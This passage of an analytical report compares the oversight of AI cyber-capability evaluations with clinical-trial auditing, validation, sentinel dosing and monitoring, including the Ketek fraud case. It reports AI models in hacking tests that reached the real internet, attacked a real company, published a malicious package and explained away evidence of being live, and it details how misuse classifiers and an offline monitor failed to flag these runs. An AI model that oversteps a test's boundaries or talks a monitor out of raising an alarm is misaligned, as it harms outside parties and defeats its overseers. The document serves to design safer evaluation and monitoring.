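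The lab gets a short, fixed period to correct factual errors and request redactions. The conclusion doesn't need the lab's approval, and the evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the score. If the evaluator finds a security flaw in the network, it reports the flaw but doesn't repair it, because otherwise it would be assessing its own repair the next time.

Some assessors prefer to bring their own tests, and this arrangement must not prevent that. OpenAI's earlier account of external testing describes open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. Such teams often notice dangers that the lab's tests miss. They could still design the tasks and write up the results, as long as the lab or another contractor hosted and sealed the environment.

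The most practical difficulty is finding enough qualified firms. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. METR is stretched even with its new funding. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a passage that describes METR as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. If every hacking test needed both a contractor and a separate assessor, some tests would probably not happen, or would be checked by an assessor without the skill to spot a bad test.

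But the rule applies to each test rather than each firm, so Irregular could build a test for one lab and assess a test someone else built for another. Judging results also takes fewer people than building an environment, particularly if the assessor has reviewed the scenario before the new model is ready. The assessor doesn't have to repeat every test. The forum notes that assessors who replicate a developer's tests commonly focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

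If firms can swap roles in such a small field, two contractors that regularly assess each other's tests may go easy on each other, or a contractor may use an assessment to damage a rival. Disclosure would help, as would a waiting period before a firm assesses a company that has recently paid it or competed with it for a contract. Until there are more firms, a lab could reserve full separation for the tests that determine which safeguards a model needs, and label the rest as its own results.

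## Checking the contractor and the test environment before a run

A lab that controls containment still has to rely on the contractor, which usually knows the test environment better. Before approving a run, the lab needs evidence that the contractor is competent and that the network is sealed. Drug sponsors have a similar problem with the firms that run their trials. They vet a contractor before hiring it, test its computer systems before relying on them, and often give a new drug to one volunteer before the rest.

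### Auditing the contractor

A qualification audit is a client's examination of a contractor before giving it work. Under the guideline E6(R3), published in Europe by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the sponsor is responsible for assessing whether a service provider can do the work adequately. The sponsor should have access to the provider's operating procedures and performance figures when choosing and overseeing it. The guideline doesn't require an audit in every case, since the amount of checking should match the trial's complexity and risks. Any auditors the sponsor sends should be independent of the work they examine and should document their findings.

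Auditors look mostly at how the contractor works. The University of California, San Francisco guide *ICH-GCP E6(R3) Service Providers* (2026) lists change control, problem handling, data protection and staff training. At an evaluation contractor, an auditor could ask who may change a network setting, what the firm did about its last few faults, and whether the staff who launch runs know when to stop one.

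E6(R3) lets a provider rely on quality processes that it didn't design for trials, as long as they suit the purpose. An AI lab should be careful about relying on a contractor's ordinary security in the same way, even if that security is excellent. Most security systems protect an organization from outsiders and sometimes from its own staff, but Irregular points out that few tools protect third parties from a skilled model on the inside. The auditor therefore has to ask specifically about traffic leaving the network.

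The auditor should also check the procedures against past work. EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* calls for qualified staff to examine a software vendor, with enough time to review a suitable number of key requirements and their tests. At Irregular, an auditor could have picked five past scenarios and asked for the test result showing that each network was sealed. Irregular could not have produced these results if nobody had configured the isolation controls.

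EMA's *Notice to sponsors on validation and qualification of computerised systems* (2026) tells sponsors not to use a system if its vendor won't accept an audit beforehand, share the system's specifications or admit inspectors. This applies even to systems that many sponsors have used for years, because serious faults could go unnoticed if auditors can't look. AI labs would benefit from the same rule. The fact that other clients had hired Irregular was no evidence that any of them had checked the network, though each client could easily have been reassured by it.

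### Sharing one audit among several clients

If four labs each audited the same contractor, they would repeat much of the work, and the contractor would spend a lot of time hosting them. Drug makers have had this problem with their suppliers. In *Rx-360 Audit Programs*, Lewers and Blenkinsop (2010) described some suppliers that received many duplicate audit requests and others that customers seldom audited, for instance because each customer bought little. Lewers and Blenkinsop were writing to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, as lawyers for Rx-360, a consortium of drug companies and suppliers.

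Rx-360 grew out of a meeting between industry executives and an FDA official after a contamination of the blood thinner heparin. Rx-360's *About the JoinT Audit Program* attributes 81 US deaths to the contamination. Its joint audits let several members sponsor a single audit of a supplier they share, as Rx-360's *Integrating a Third Party Audit Provider* (2018) explains. In outline, the procedure that Lewers and Blenkinsop set out works like this:

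1. A member asks the consortium's secretariat for an audit, and the secretariat finds out whether other members want to join. The sponsors don't learn one another's names.
2. The secretariat gives the supplier the sponsors' names. The supplier can refuse the audit or exclude any sponsor without giving a reason.
3. The consortium hires an outside auditor that meets its minimum requirements.
4. The supplier answers a questionnaire, agrees to an audit plan and hosts the audit.
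5. The auditor rates each finding as "critical" or "other", and reports critical findings to all the sponsors immediately, before drafting the report.
6. The supplier can dispute a finding. A majority of the sponsors settles the wording of the final report, but each sponsor can still reach its own conclusion.

Competitors that act together toward a supplier risk breaking antitrust law, so Rx-360 approached the FTC about its plans. FTC staff replied that they did not currently intend to recommend a challenge, because the programs did not require members to exchange competitively significant information, protected suppliers from members jointly misusing the programs, and seemed likely to promote safety (FTC, 2010). AI labs could copy these features, but they would still need their own legal advice because the opinion was not binding and covered only Rx-360's plans.

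The arrangement suits evaluation contractors well. A lab may not want its competitors to know it is about to test a new model, and hiding the sponsors' names helps keep this secret, although the labs might guess in such a small field. Immediate reporting of critical findings would also have been useful in July 2026, when Anthropic knew about the open connection several days before OpenAI did.

Labs should change one of the rules, however. A drug supplier may want to exclude a sponsor that competes with it, but an evaluation contractor should not be able to keep a containment fault secret from a lab whose models run on the same network. If the contractor is worried about its trade secrets, the auditor can leave them out and still report the fault.

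Joint audits have spread slowly among drug makers. According to BioPharm International's *Supplier Audit Program Marks Progress*, Rx-360 hoped to conduct more than 100 in a year, while its founding chair, Martin VanTrieste, thought thousands of suppliers could benefit. Some suppliers worried that joint audits would harm their relations with customers, and leading manufacturers were reluctant to give up their own audits. That reluctance is partly reasonable, because if all four labs rely on one auditor, they will all miss any fault the auditor misses.

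An audit of an evaluation contractor also goes out of date quickly. Lewers and Blenkinsop wrote that drug makers generally audited a site once every several years, and Rx-360 planned to keep shared reports available for up to 48 months. An evaluation contractor may rebuild its network several times in that period. An audit can show that a contractor has good habits, but each test environment needs its own check.

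### Testing the system before use

Drug trials depend on software that assigns patients to treatments, calculates doses and stores results. Sponsors have to validate this software. According to the EMA's notice, validation means showing and documenting that a system can consistently meet its specified requirements, from its design until the sponsor stops using it.

Validation begins with a list of requirements, each of which gets at least one test or other check. Before running a test, staff write down the software version, the starting conditions, the steps and the result they expect. The tester, preferably someone other than the person who wrote the test, records what happened and whether the system passed. If the system fails a critical requirement, someone has to fix the fault or reduce the risk before the trial uses the system. The sponsor then approves the validation report and signs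 the release.

An AI test needs requirements that a tester can show to be true or false, such as "No machine available to the model can connect to any outside address except the model's own interface," rather than a vague one such as "the environment is secure."

E6(R3) calls for validating both a system's standard functions and the way staff have configured it for a particular trial. In the Irregular case, Lahav said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes. If so, the controls themselves may have worked, and Irregular's platform could have passed a general test. Only a test of the scenario as configured would have revealed the open connection.

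The guideline also covers the interfaces between systems, because systems that work separately can fail when connected. In an AI evaluation, the lab's harness has to work with the contractor's machines. If someone had tested the stop command on the complete setup in January, they would probably have noticed that it didn't work.

A sponsor may use a vendor's test records instead of repeating all the tests, provided it has examined the vendor and found the records adequate. The EMA recognizes that vendors sometimes release new versions too quickly for a sponsor to validate them. In that case, it expects the sponsor to evaluate the vendor's testing process, strengthen its own periodic reviews, and avoid new functions until someone has validated them. An AI lab with three days to complete a test could similarly audit the contractor's testing process months ahead, then use the available time to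 check whatever has changed.

Validation covers only the failures that someone thought to test for. An ordinary connection test would not have found the unknown software flaw that let OpenAI's models escape in July. A sealed network therefore also needs containment testing, in which people or models look for weaknesses in the seal.

### What Anthropic asks of its partners

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the Irregular incidents. It admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. On August 31, 2026, it published a set of practices and said it had asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to them. It has since resumed the outside tests and says it follows the same practices internally.

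By default, a partner must run hacking tests in a hardened environment without internet access. The only permitted outside connection is to the model, and the partner keeps the access keys outside the environment, where the model can't reach them. The partner must verify this configuration before every evaluation. It must also test containment under close human supervision, ideally at length before the evaluation begins, and confirm that each challenge is solvable. Every prompt must state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries, with the boundaries phrased as instructions. The run must also be monitored.

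The rule on solvable tasks comes from Anthropic's observation that a model whose target is offline often looks for another way to finish the challenge. A partner can check that a task is solvable by having an engineer or a script complete it from the model's starting point. But the target also has to remain available throughout the run. The internal research model had a target when its run began and lost it after 24 hours, so the task would have passed a check at the start.

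A target can stay online and still be too hard for the model, as the one given to Claude Opus 4.7 was. Labs can't avoid this by choosing only tasks the model can do, since they run the tests to find its limits. The rule removes broken tests, but the lab still needs to give a frustrated model a way to quit.

Anthropic's practices are commitments, and its post describes no outside check that partners keep them. The post also doesn't name the partners that have agreed to them. The table lists the evidence each practice could produce and who could examine it.

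| What the partner commits to | Evidence it could produce | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default | Network settings and dated connection tests | The lab, or an auditor with access |
| Verification before every evaluation | A record of each check, with the tester's name | The lab, if the partner shares the record |
| Containment testing | A report on the weaknesses found and fixed | The lab or a specialist assessor, since publication could help attackers |
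| Solvable challenges | A working solution and the target's shutdown settings | The lab or an assessor |
| Scope phrased as instructions | The prompt | The lab or an assessor, and anyone if the lab publishes it after the test |

The public can currently verify almost none of this. The prompt is the easiest item to disclose, because a lab could publish it after retiring the scenario. For the rest, an outsider would have to trust the lab, the partner or an assessor that has seen the records.

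Drug sponsors also keep their audits private, so privacy alone is not the problem. E6(R3) even advises regulators against routinely requesting audit reports, to preserve the independence and value of audits. But a drug regulator can ask for a report if it suspects serious violations, and it can inspect the contractor directly. Government guidance on AI testing has no equivalent yet. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends technical controls and verifying containment again before restarting after an incident, but all ten of its practices are voluntary.

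### Does a realistic test need the internet?

Irregular accepts that internet access may let a model get past the boundaries of a test, but argues that some tests need it anyway. Criminals can look up software flaws, download tools and search for leaked passwords. A model that can't do these things during a test may score low but be much more dangerous when a criminal uses it. If the lab then releases it with weak safeguards, it could harm far more people than a test that goes wrong. A sealed environment may also look artificial, which makes the model more likely to identify it as a test and behave differently.

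The reason to isolate the test environment is that an open connection puts outsiders at risk, and they have no way to allow for it. Isolation makes the test less realistic and the score less accurate, but the lab can allow for that by choosing stronger safeguards. Isolation also protects outsiders when something else fails. On a sealed network, the matching company name, the badly worded prompt and the broken stop command at Irregular would have spoiled some results without harming anyone outside.

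The break-ins do little to support the argument for realism, because Irregular says the internet access was unintentional. They also weaken it slightly, because Claude Mythos 5 was on the real internet but explained away the evidence of this. A live connection therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will take its surroundings to be real.

Irregular and Anthropic differ less on internet access than they may seem to, because Irregular wants access only for some tests and Anthropic allows exceptions to its default. For an unreleased model, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given its models internet access, and it tightened its controls before resuming most of its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*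 (2026).

Contractors can often copy part of the internet into the test environment instead of connecting to it. A private copy of a software registry, for example, lets a model download real packages, while anything it uploads stays inside the test. This would have contained the malicious package that Mythos 5 published. A private copy is less useful for open-ended research, because it contains only what the contractor thought to include.

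The most sensible approach is to run the sealed version first and report its limits alongside the score. If the result leaves real doubt about which safeguards the model needs, the lab can consider a smaller number of runs with internet access limited to listed addresses and a person watching throughout. To justify these runs, the contractor should have to explain what the sealed version can't measure. It isn't enough to say that attackers use the internet, because that is true of almost every hacking scenario.

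### Starting with a single run

Early drug trials often begin with sentinel dosing, in which one volunteer receives the drug and staff observe the effects before dosing anyone else. European regulators first recommended this in 2007, after the TGN1412 trial, in which staff dosed volunteers only ten minutes apart. The European Medicines Agency's current guideline on first-in-human trials considers sentinel dosing appropriate for the first dose in any group. If the trial uses a placebo, a second volunteer can receive the placebo at the same time. Staff review all available data from these volunteers before continuing.

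*First-in-Human Phase I Trial to Assess the Safety and Immunogenicity* describes how a trial of a COVID-19 vaccine booster staggered its vaccinations. Each dose level had 12 volunteers. Staff vaccinated one and observed that person for at least 48 hours, then vaccinated two more at least four hours apart. If no safety concerns arose, they vaccinated four others. After another 48 hours, they vaccinated the last five.

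The plan for such a trial also needs stopping rules. In trials on healthy volunteers, the EMA wants dosing to stop if even one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused. Staff can restart dosing under conditions they set beforehand. Otherwise, the sponsor must submit a substantial amendment to the plan.

Regulators differ on how strictly to apply sentinel dosing. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the UK regulator accepted trials without it if the sponsor gave a good reason, while the German regulator regularly objected when it was missing.

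Bonate, Rogge and colleagues (2025), in *Sentinel Dosing*, argue for the more flexible approach because one volunteer reveals little about uncommon harms. If a drug seriously harms 10% of the people who take it, there is only a one in ten chance that a single sentinel will be harmed. With six people on the drug, the chance that at least one will be harmed is still only about one in two. Some harms also appear only after the observation period. In the trial of BIA 10-2474, which killed a volunteer, the serious effects came after five or six days of repeated doses. Bonate and colleagues warn that an uneventful first dose can create a false sense of security.

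The numbers are much worse for an AI test. Suppose one run in 10,000 led to a break-in, the upper limit of Irregular's estimate, and the runs were independent. One hundred trial runs would have about a 1% chance of including a break-in, and a lab would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The incidents also tended to come late, often after hundreds of turns, so a short trial run would be even less likely to include one.

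A first run can reveal faults in the environment, which are much more common than break-ins. An open connection or a target that switches off too early affects every run that uses the same configuration, even if the model never uses the connection. The staff reviewing the first run should therefore look for any sign that the setup differs from the plan, even if the model behaves well.

A full-length first run is hard to fit into a schedule of 48 to 72 hours, because a day-long run and a review of its transcript and network logs would take a third or more of that time. The contractor could save some time by doing a long run with an older model when it first builds the scenario, then a shorter run with the new model. This would test the environment properly but reveal less about how the new model behaves when it is stuck.

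Bonate and colleagues want sponsors to use sentinels where the risk justifies the delay, for example when a drug works in a new way or can cause harm that staff can't easily reverse. A lab could likewise reserve the full-length first run for a new generation of model, a rebuilt network or any test with internet access.

Labs could also borrow the drug-trial practice of increasing the dose gradually. The EMA wants staff to review one group's results before giving the next group a higher dose. The closest equivalent in an AI test is the token budget, since a model with more tokens can work on a task for longer. A lab could review the runs at 10 million tokens before allowing 100 million.

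### A checklist for one scenario

The earlier example tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Suppose the lab and contractor have agreed on a sealed network, 1,000 runs and a limit of 24 hours per run. They could use the following checklist on the day of the test, with the lab giving final approval.

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | The network settings, scenario and model version match the approved record | Anything differs without approval from both companies |
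| Network | Test connections from every machine the model can use fail to reach the outside, except the model's own interface | Any other connection succeeds |
| Fictional names | Searches that day find no real owner for any company, domain or software package in the scenario, except the contractor | A real owner turns up, or nobody has done the search that day |
| Solvable task | A script completes the task from the model's starting point, and the target will stay up for more than 24 hours | The script fails, or the target could shut down during a run |
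| Prompt | It lists the permitted targets and actions and forbids the model to go beyond them | A boundary is missing, or appears only as a claim such as "there is no internet access" |
| Stopping | The lab's stop command and the contractor's cut-off each end a practice run within one minute | Either one fails or takes longer |
| First run | A person reads the whole transcript and the network logs and finds no attempt to leave the scope | The model makes any such attempt, or the logs are incomplete |

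A failure in any row should block the remaining runs until someone has fixed the cause and repeated the check. The one-minute limit is an example, but the companies need to choose some limit beforehand. Otherwise, under pressure to finish, they may accept whatever result they got.

A test connection may fail because the network is sealed or because the testing tool is broken, and the result looks the same either way. As a control, the tester should first confirm that the tool connects from a machine known to have internet access.

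A general web search isn't enough to check the names in the test environment, because the real domain that Irregular's check missed was not widely known. The contractor should look up each domain in the registration records, which include obscure sites. It should also search company registers and software registries, and repeat all these searches on the day of the test.

Near matches between a name in the test environment and the name of a real site are harder to judge than exact matches. In one instance at Irregular, a model ended up on a site whose name was only somewhat similar, but a contractor can't rule out every similar name. An exact match should always fail the check, while a near match could pass on a sealed network if the lab approves it. If the model will have internet access, a near match should fail too.

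The contractor could avoid most of this work by using reserved domain endings such as ".test" and ".example", which nobody can register. But a model may infer from these endings that it is in a test. Buying an ordinary domain for each fictional company costs little and looks more natural.

The network check would have prevented all four break-ins in Anthropic's incidents if the tester had run it on the actual configuration. The other checks would have caught less. The name search would have protected the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, and the check on the target's shutdown time would have flagged the research model's test. Neither would have helped in January, when the target was working at the start and the model made it unreachable.

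## Monitoring runs and auditing the records

Checks before a run can show that a network is sealed at the start, but someone still has to notice if the model misbehaves or the setup changes during the test. Drug sponsors call this job monitoring. Their experience suggests that finding a problem can be easier than getting someone to act on it, and that checking more records doesn't necessarily reduce errors. AI tests add another difficulty because a break-in is very rare and looks much like the hacking the test requires.

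### How sponsors monitor a trial

The sponsor, or a CRO working for it, sends monitors to the trial sites. They check that each patient exists and has signed a consent form, and that staff follow the protocol and report side effects. They also do source data verification, which means comparing the data a site sent to the sponsor with the original records, such as medical charts and laboratory reports. If the data describe a patient as having bronchitis, the monitor looks for the diagnosis in the chart.

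In central monitoring, the sponsor's staff examine the data from all the sites together without visiting them. A statistician might look for a site that reports suspiciously few side effects or whose laboratory results barely vary. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial protocols, cites evidence that these checks improve several measures of data quality.

Risk-based monitoring focuses on the errors that would do the most damage. *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of British academic trials, traces the spread of this approach to guidance that US and European regulators published in 2013. CT Toolkit's *Trial Management and Monitoring* explains that sponsors can set, in advance, thresholds that trigger extra data checks or a visit.

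An audit differs from monitoring mainly in who does it. Monitors work with a site throughout the trial and help its staff correct mistakes, so they are helping the sponsor run the trial. Auditors take no part in running it. They examine a selection of the work, including the monitoring, and report whether it met the rules.

### Does closer monitoring prevent errors?

The best evidence comes from a German study called ADAMON. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to two levels of monitoring. At 104 sites, monitors checked all the data for every patient against the source records. The other 109 had a lighter, risk-based plan.

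In a medium-risk trial, the lighter plan called for a visit after the first one or two patients had joined. Monitors then checked every patient's consent form, but verified other key data for only 20% of patients, or 50% at sites with noticeable problems. In a low-risk trial, each site normally had one visit. Central monitoring could prompt extra visits in either case.

Monitors spent 2.7 times as long at the fully checked sites as at those on the lighter plan. Independent auditors, who did not know which plan each site had followed, then examined the records of 1,618 patients and found at least one major violation in 996 (61.6%). The rate was 64% under full checking and 59% under the lighter plan. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues estimated almost no difference between the plans, and calculated that full checking could have reduced the rate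 by at most 8.2 percentage points.

Monitoring helped correct some errors. Of 432 consent problems that monitors reported, 69% had disappeared by the audit. But patients who joined a site later had no fewer violations than earlier patients, so the visits apparently did not teach staff to avoid mistakes. Brosteanu and colleagues attribute much of the high error rate to needlessly complicated or ambiguous protocols, which monitoring could not fix.

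ADAMON compared more monitoring with less, but did not test the effect of having no visits. A study within START, a large international HIV trial, came closer to doing so. In *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020) compare 99 sites that received annual visits with 97 that did not. All the sites had central monitoring and did their own checks twice a year. Reviewers recorded serious errors for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others.

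Some of these errors would presumably have gone unnoticed without the visits. The visits cost more than $2 million, or roughly $40,000 for each additional participant found to have an error. Wyman Engen and colleagues thought the visits' findings were of limited benefit to the trial. They found no fraud at either group of sites, so the study provides little evidence about whether visits are good at catching it.

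Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* reviewed eight studies, including these two. It reports with moderate confidence that risk-based monitoring is no worse than extensive site visits at preventing major errors, and it reports most of its other findings with lower confidence. The evidence on using warning signs to choose which sites to visit is especially weak. Combined results from two studies suggested that visits chosen this way found 1.83 times as many problems as routine visits, but the plausible range ran from about half as many to more than six times as many.

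These results support a common criticism of GCP, that it generates paperwork that does little to protect patients. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 214 monitoring visits. Of their 2,961 findings, 46.2% were administrative and few concerned patient safety. Even the major violations in ADAMON included many consent forms with a missing or late date, and its auditors found no evidence that any patient had joined a trial unknowingly. *Ensuring trial validity by data quality* argued as early as 2008 that sponsors were wasting money on inefficient visits when they could spend it on larger trials.

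Better design could replace many of the visits. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) describes TEMPER, a British study that paired sites that had set off a warning with similar sites that had not, and sent monitors to both. A later analysis, *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, reports major or critical findings at 81 of 94 visits. If the trials had taken every feasible step to prevent errors or catch them centrally, only six visits would have produced such findings. This is a best case, since no trial would carry out every step perfectly.

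AI labs should be careful about applying this evidence. ADAMON excluded high-risk trials, and a hacking test with safeguards switched off is high-risk. Light checking also worked in ADAMON partly because errors were so common that a sample of patients revealed them. A sample of AI runs could reveal a setup fault that affects most runs, but it would probably miss a break-in that happens once in thousands of runs.

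### The Ketek trial

In a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, monitors found clear signs of fraud at one site, but their warnings had very little effect. Aventis ran the trial, study 3014, in 2001 and 2002 to compare Ketek with an older antibiotic in ordinary medical practice. It planned to recruit 24,000 patients and hired PPD, a CRO, to monitor the sites.

The site with the most patients belonged to Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Alabama who worked alone and had never taken part in an FDA-regulated study. She enrolled 407 people in about three months, and Aventis paid her $400 for each. Ann Marie Cisneros, one of PPD's monitors, testified to Congress that this was about 1% of the adults in the town of Gadsden, where another site had recruited just 12 people (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud*, 2008).

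The FDA reconstructed the visits to the site in its 2007 *Warning Letter* to Sanofi-Aventis, the company that Aventis had become part of.

| Date | Patients enrolled | Visitors | What they found or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 29, 2001 | 65 | PPD | The study coordinator had dated consent forms on behalf of patients and the doctor |
| January 17–18, 2002 | 327 | Aventis auditors | Staff didn't know which side effects they had to report, and someone had written over dates on consent forms |
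| February 18–21, 2002 | 407 | PPD | Laboratory results were suspiciously similar, and one patient's signature did not match her or his chart |
| April 1–5, 2002 | 407, all finished | PPD | Some patients were ineligible, and records did not show that patients had the disease under study |
| October 8–10, 2002 | Study over | PPD and Aventis | They prepared the site for an FDA inspection |

By PPD's second visit, the site had stopped enrolling. The protocol originally allowed at most 50 patients per site, but in December Aventis raised the limit to 500 without adequately adjusting the monitoring. As of early March, PPD and Aventis had together verified the records of only 49 patients at the site, or 12%, although the monitoring plan called for 25%.

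Cisneros took part in the February visit. She testified that every consent form had a discrepancy and that one was a blatant forgery. Kirkman-Campbell had enrolled her entire staff, and had enrolled patients when her office was closed. Cisneros was worried enough to call Copernicus, the ethics board overseeing the study, though monitors don't normally do this. She said a person she took to be its president shared her concerns but preferred to wait and see what Aventis did. She also emailed her findings to PPD's head of quality assurance, copying Aventis staff, and discussed them on a conference call between the two companies.

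Aventis responded by looking for innocent explanations. PPD had warned that the laboratory results were "so uniform as to potentially be the same sample", meaning that one person's blood might have supplied the results for several patients. A statistician at Aventis tried to calculate the odds of so many matches arising by chance. He couldn't settle on a definition of "similar", so he compared Kirkman-Campbell's site with the two next-largest recruiters. One of them showed the same unusual consistency, and he concluded that a systematic pattern at Kirkman-Campbell's site was unlikely. But the FDA pointed out that both sites might have had the same problem.

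He also checked the patients' birth dates for the repeated digits that often appear when people invent numbers, and found no obvious pattern. The FDA objected that the details could have come from real people who never took part. Months later, Aventis auditors decided that the mismatched signature was not a forgery, partly because nobody seemed to have tried to imitate the real one.

Much of the remaining effort went into paperwork. During the April visit alone, staff wrote at least 89 "memos to file", notes explaining departures from the rules. The FDA eventually counted more than 125 such memos for the site. An Aventis manager told the agency that the memos were meant to train the doctor, but conceded this had little value once the patients had finished. PPD stopped pursuing unanswered questions in July 2002, and Aventis submitted the study's results to the FDA that month.

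A routine FDA inspection in October then raised suspicions that Kirkman-Campbell had invented patients and data. She pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud over a fictitious patient, and a court sentenced her to 57 months in prison. The court also fined her $557,251 and ordered her to repay Aventis $925,774, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *'PPD knew about Ketek clinical trial fraud'* (2007).

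The problems extended beyond her site. The FDA inspected eight sites and considered the data from four of them unreliable. *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office, quotes an internal FDA memo from March 2004, which concluded that nobody could vouch for the data from any site in the study. The FDA approved Ketek without relying on study 3014, according to FDAnews' *FDA Criticizes Sanofi-Aventis for Failing to Act on Ketek Trial*.

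Whether Aventis knew about the fraud remains in dispute. Cisneros testified that she, PPD and Aventis all knew. A Sanofi-Aventis spokeswoman said the company had conducted the study in good faith. An FDA investigator recommended prosecuting Aventis in 2007, but the US attorney declined. He thought a conviction was highly unlikely because the FDA hadn't relied on the study and had approved the drug while still investigating the doctor.

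Aventis had enough warning to intervene much earlier. If it had halted enrollment after its own audit in January, the last 80 patients would not have joined. The FDA told Aventis that it was still responsible for proper monitoring even though it had hired PPD, and that it should have promptly made the doctor comply or ended her participation.

An AI lab's agreement with its contractor should therefore set a deadline for acting on an alarm. It should also let the contractor's staff speak freely to whoever oversees the test. Cisneros testified that PPD's lawyers called her twice to remind her of her confidentiality agreement and advised her not to talk to the FDA without Aventis's approval and PPD's lawyers present.

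### Recognizing a break-in during a hacking test

Monitors at Kirkman-Campbell's site could tell something was wrong because honest sites don't normally produce forged signatures. In a hacking test, however, guessing passwords and stealing credentials are part of the assignment, so existing tools also flag legitimate moves, according to Irregular. Failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually late in a run, so a person who read only the beginning of a transcript would probably see nothing unusual.

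Anthropic's experiments support this argument. The company ran the classifiers that normally screen for misuse over the transcripts of the three incidents it disclosed in July. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When they scored only the model's actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, many of them before the model had reached the internet. Stopping runs on these flags would have prevented the break-ins, but it would also have stopped almost any hacking test.

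A more useful monitor would check the target of each action. A password attack that is legitimate against a fictional company's server is harmful against a real one, and a program can distinguish the two if it has the list of permitted systems. On a sealed network, any attempt to contact an unlisted outside address should raise an alarm. Monitoring is harder if the test includes internet access, because looking up a software manual and scouting a real company may both begin with an ordinary web request.

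Anthropic also tested two other kinds of monitor on the transcripts. The auto-mode classifier from its coding product checks each action before the model takes it. The offline monitor uses a model to review transcripts afterward, mainly for sabotage and unusually reckless behavior.

| Run | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, too few to identify the incident |
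| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model described the harm it had done |

The result for Mythos 5 is the most worrying because the monitor failed to raise an alarm after accepting the model's repeated written claims that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose to about 50%. Aventis had made a similar mistake when it relied on Kirkman-Campbell to explain the irregularities at her own site.

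But the monitor can still miss harm when the reasoning is removed. With the research model, it flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and results, because these didn't make the harm obvious. A lab could run the check twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raises an alarm. It should also compare the transcript with the network logs, as a trial monitor compares a site's data with its medical charts. The contractor should store those logs outside the test environment, where the model can't alter them.

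### Searching old transcripts

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. Its July search was much larger but missed the January break-in because the records it searched did not include that run.

For its second search, Anthropic gathered roughly 481 million transcripts from hacking tests, other evaluations, training exercises and the logs of models working for other models. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

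This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show how reliable the search was. A method that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search. It could measure reliability better by having someone outside the search team plant realistic examples of break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

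The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* expresses doubt that many other developers could carry out a search on this scale. It also notes that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that rarely searches its records will therefore have fewer incidents to report, however many have occurred.

Anthropic designed and ran both searches of its own records, so they were closer to monitoring than to an audit. In September it announced that METR had agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. An auditor with that access can look for omitted records as well as overlooked break-ins.

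### How many transcripts would someone have to read?

Irregular considers manual review necessary but insufficient. Anthropic's July search, which found six runs with break-ins among 141,006 (about one in 23,500), shows why reading a sample isn't enough. If someone reads a random fraction *f* of the transcripts, each bad run has a 1 − *f* chance of being left out, so the chance of finding at least one of the six is about 1 − (1 − *f*)⁶.

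| Share read | Transcripts | Chance of finding at least one bad run | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 6 weeks |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 14 months |
| 39% | About 55,000 | 95% | 4½ years |

The reading times assume one person working full time. The calculation also assumes that the sample is random, that the list of runs is complete, and that the reader recognizes every break-in. The last assumption is optimistic because the transcripts are so long. If the reader missed half of the bad runs they read, a 10% sample would find at least one only about 27% of the time.

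A sample that includes one bad run can also miss other incidents. Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same company. A 39% sample would have only about a 13% chance of including at least one run from each of the three incidents.

If a scenario's path to the internet was open in every run, one working connection test of that scenario would have found it. A lab with 20 scenarios would need 20 tests, whether it planned 1,000 runs or 100,000. Even a test after the first day would have revealed the fault before most of the runs.

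This comparison also assumes that the tester uses the same machines and settings as the model and knows that the connection should be closed, and that the settings stay the same between runs. Anthropic describes the 141,006 runs as ones in which Claude could have obtained internet access, which doesn't establish that the path was open every time. If a fault appeared at random in one run in ten, the tester would need to check 29 runs, still far fewer than 55,000, to have a 95% chance of catching it.

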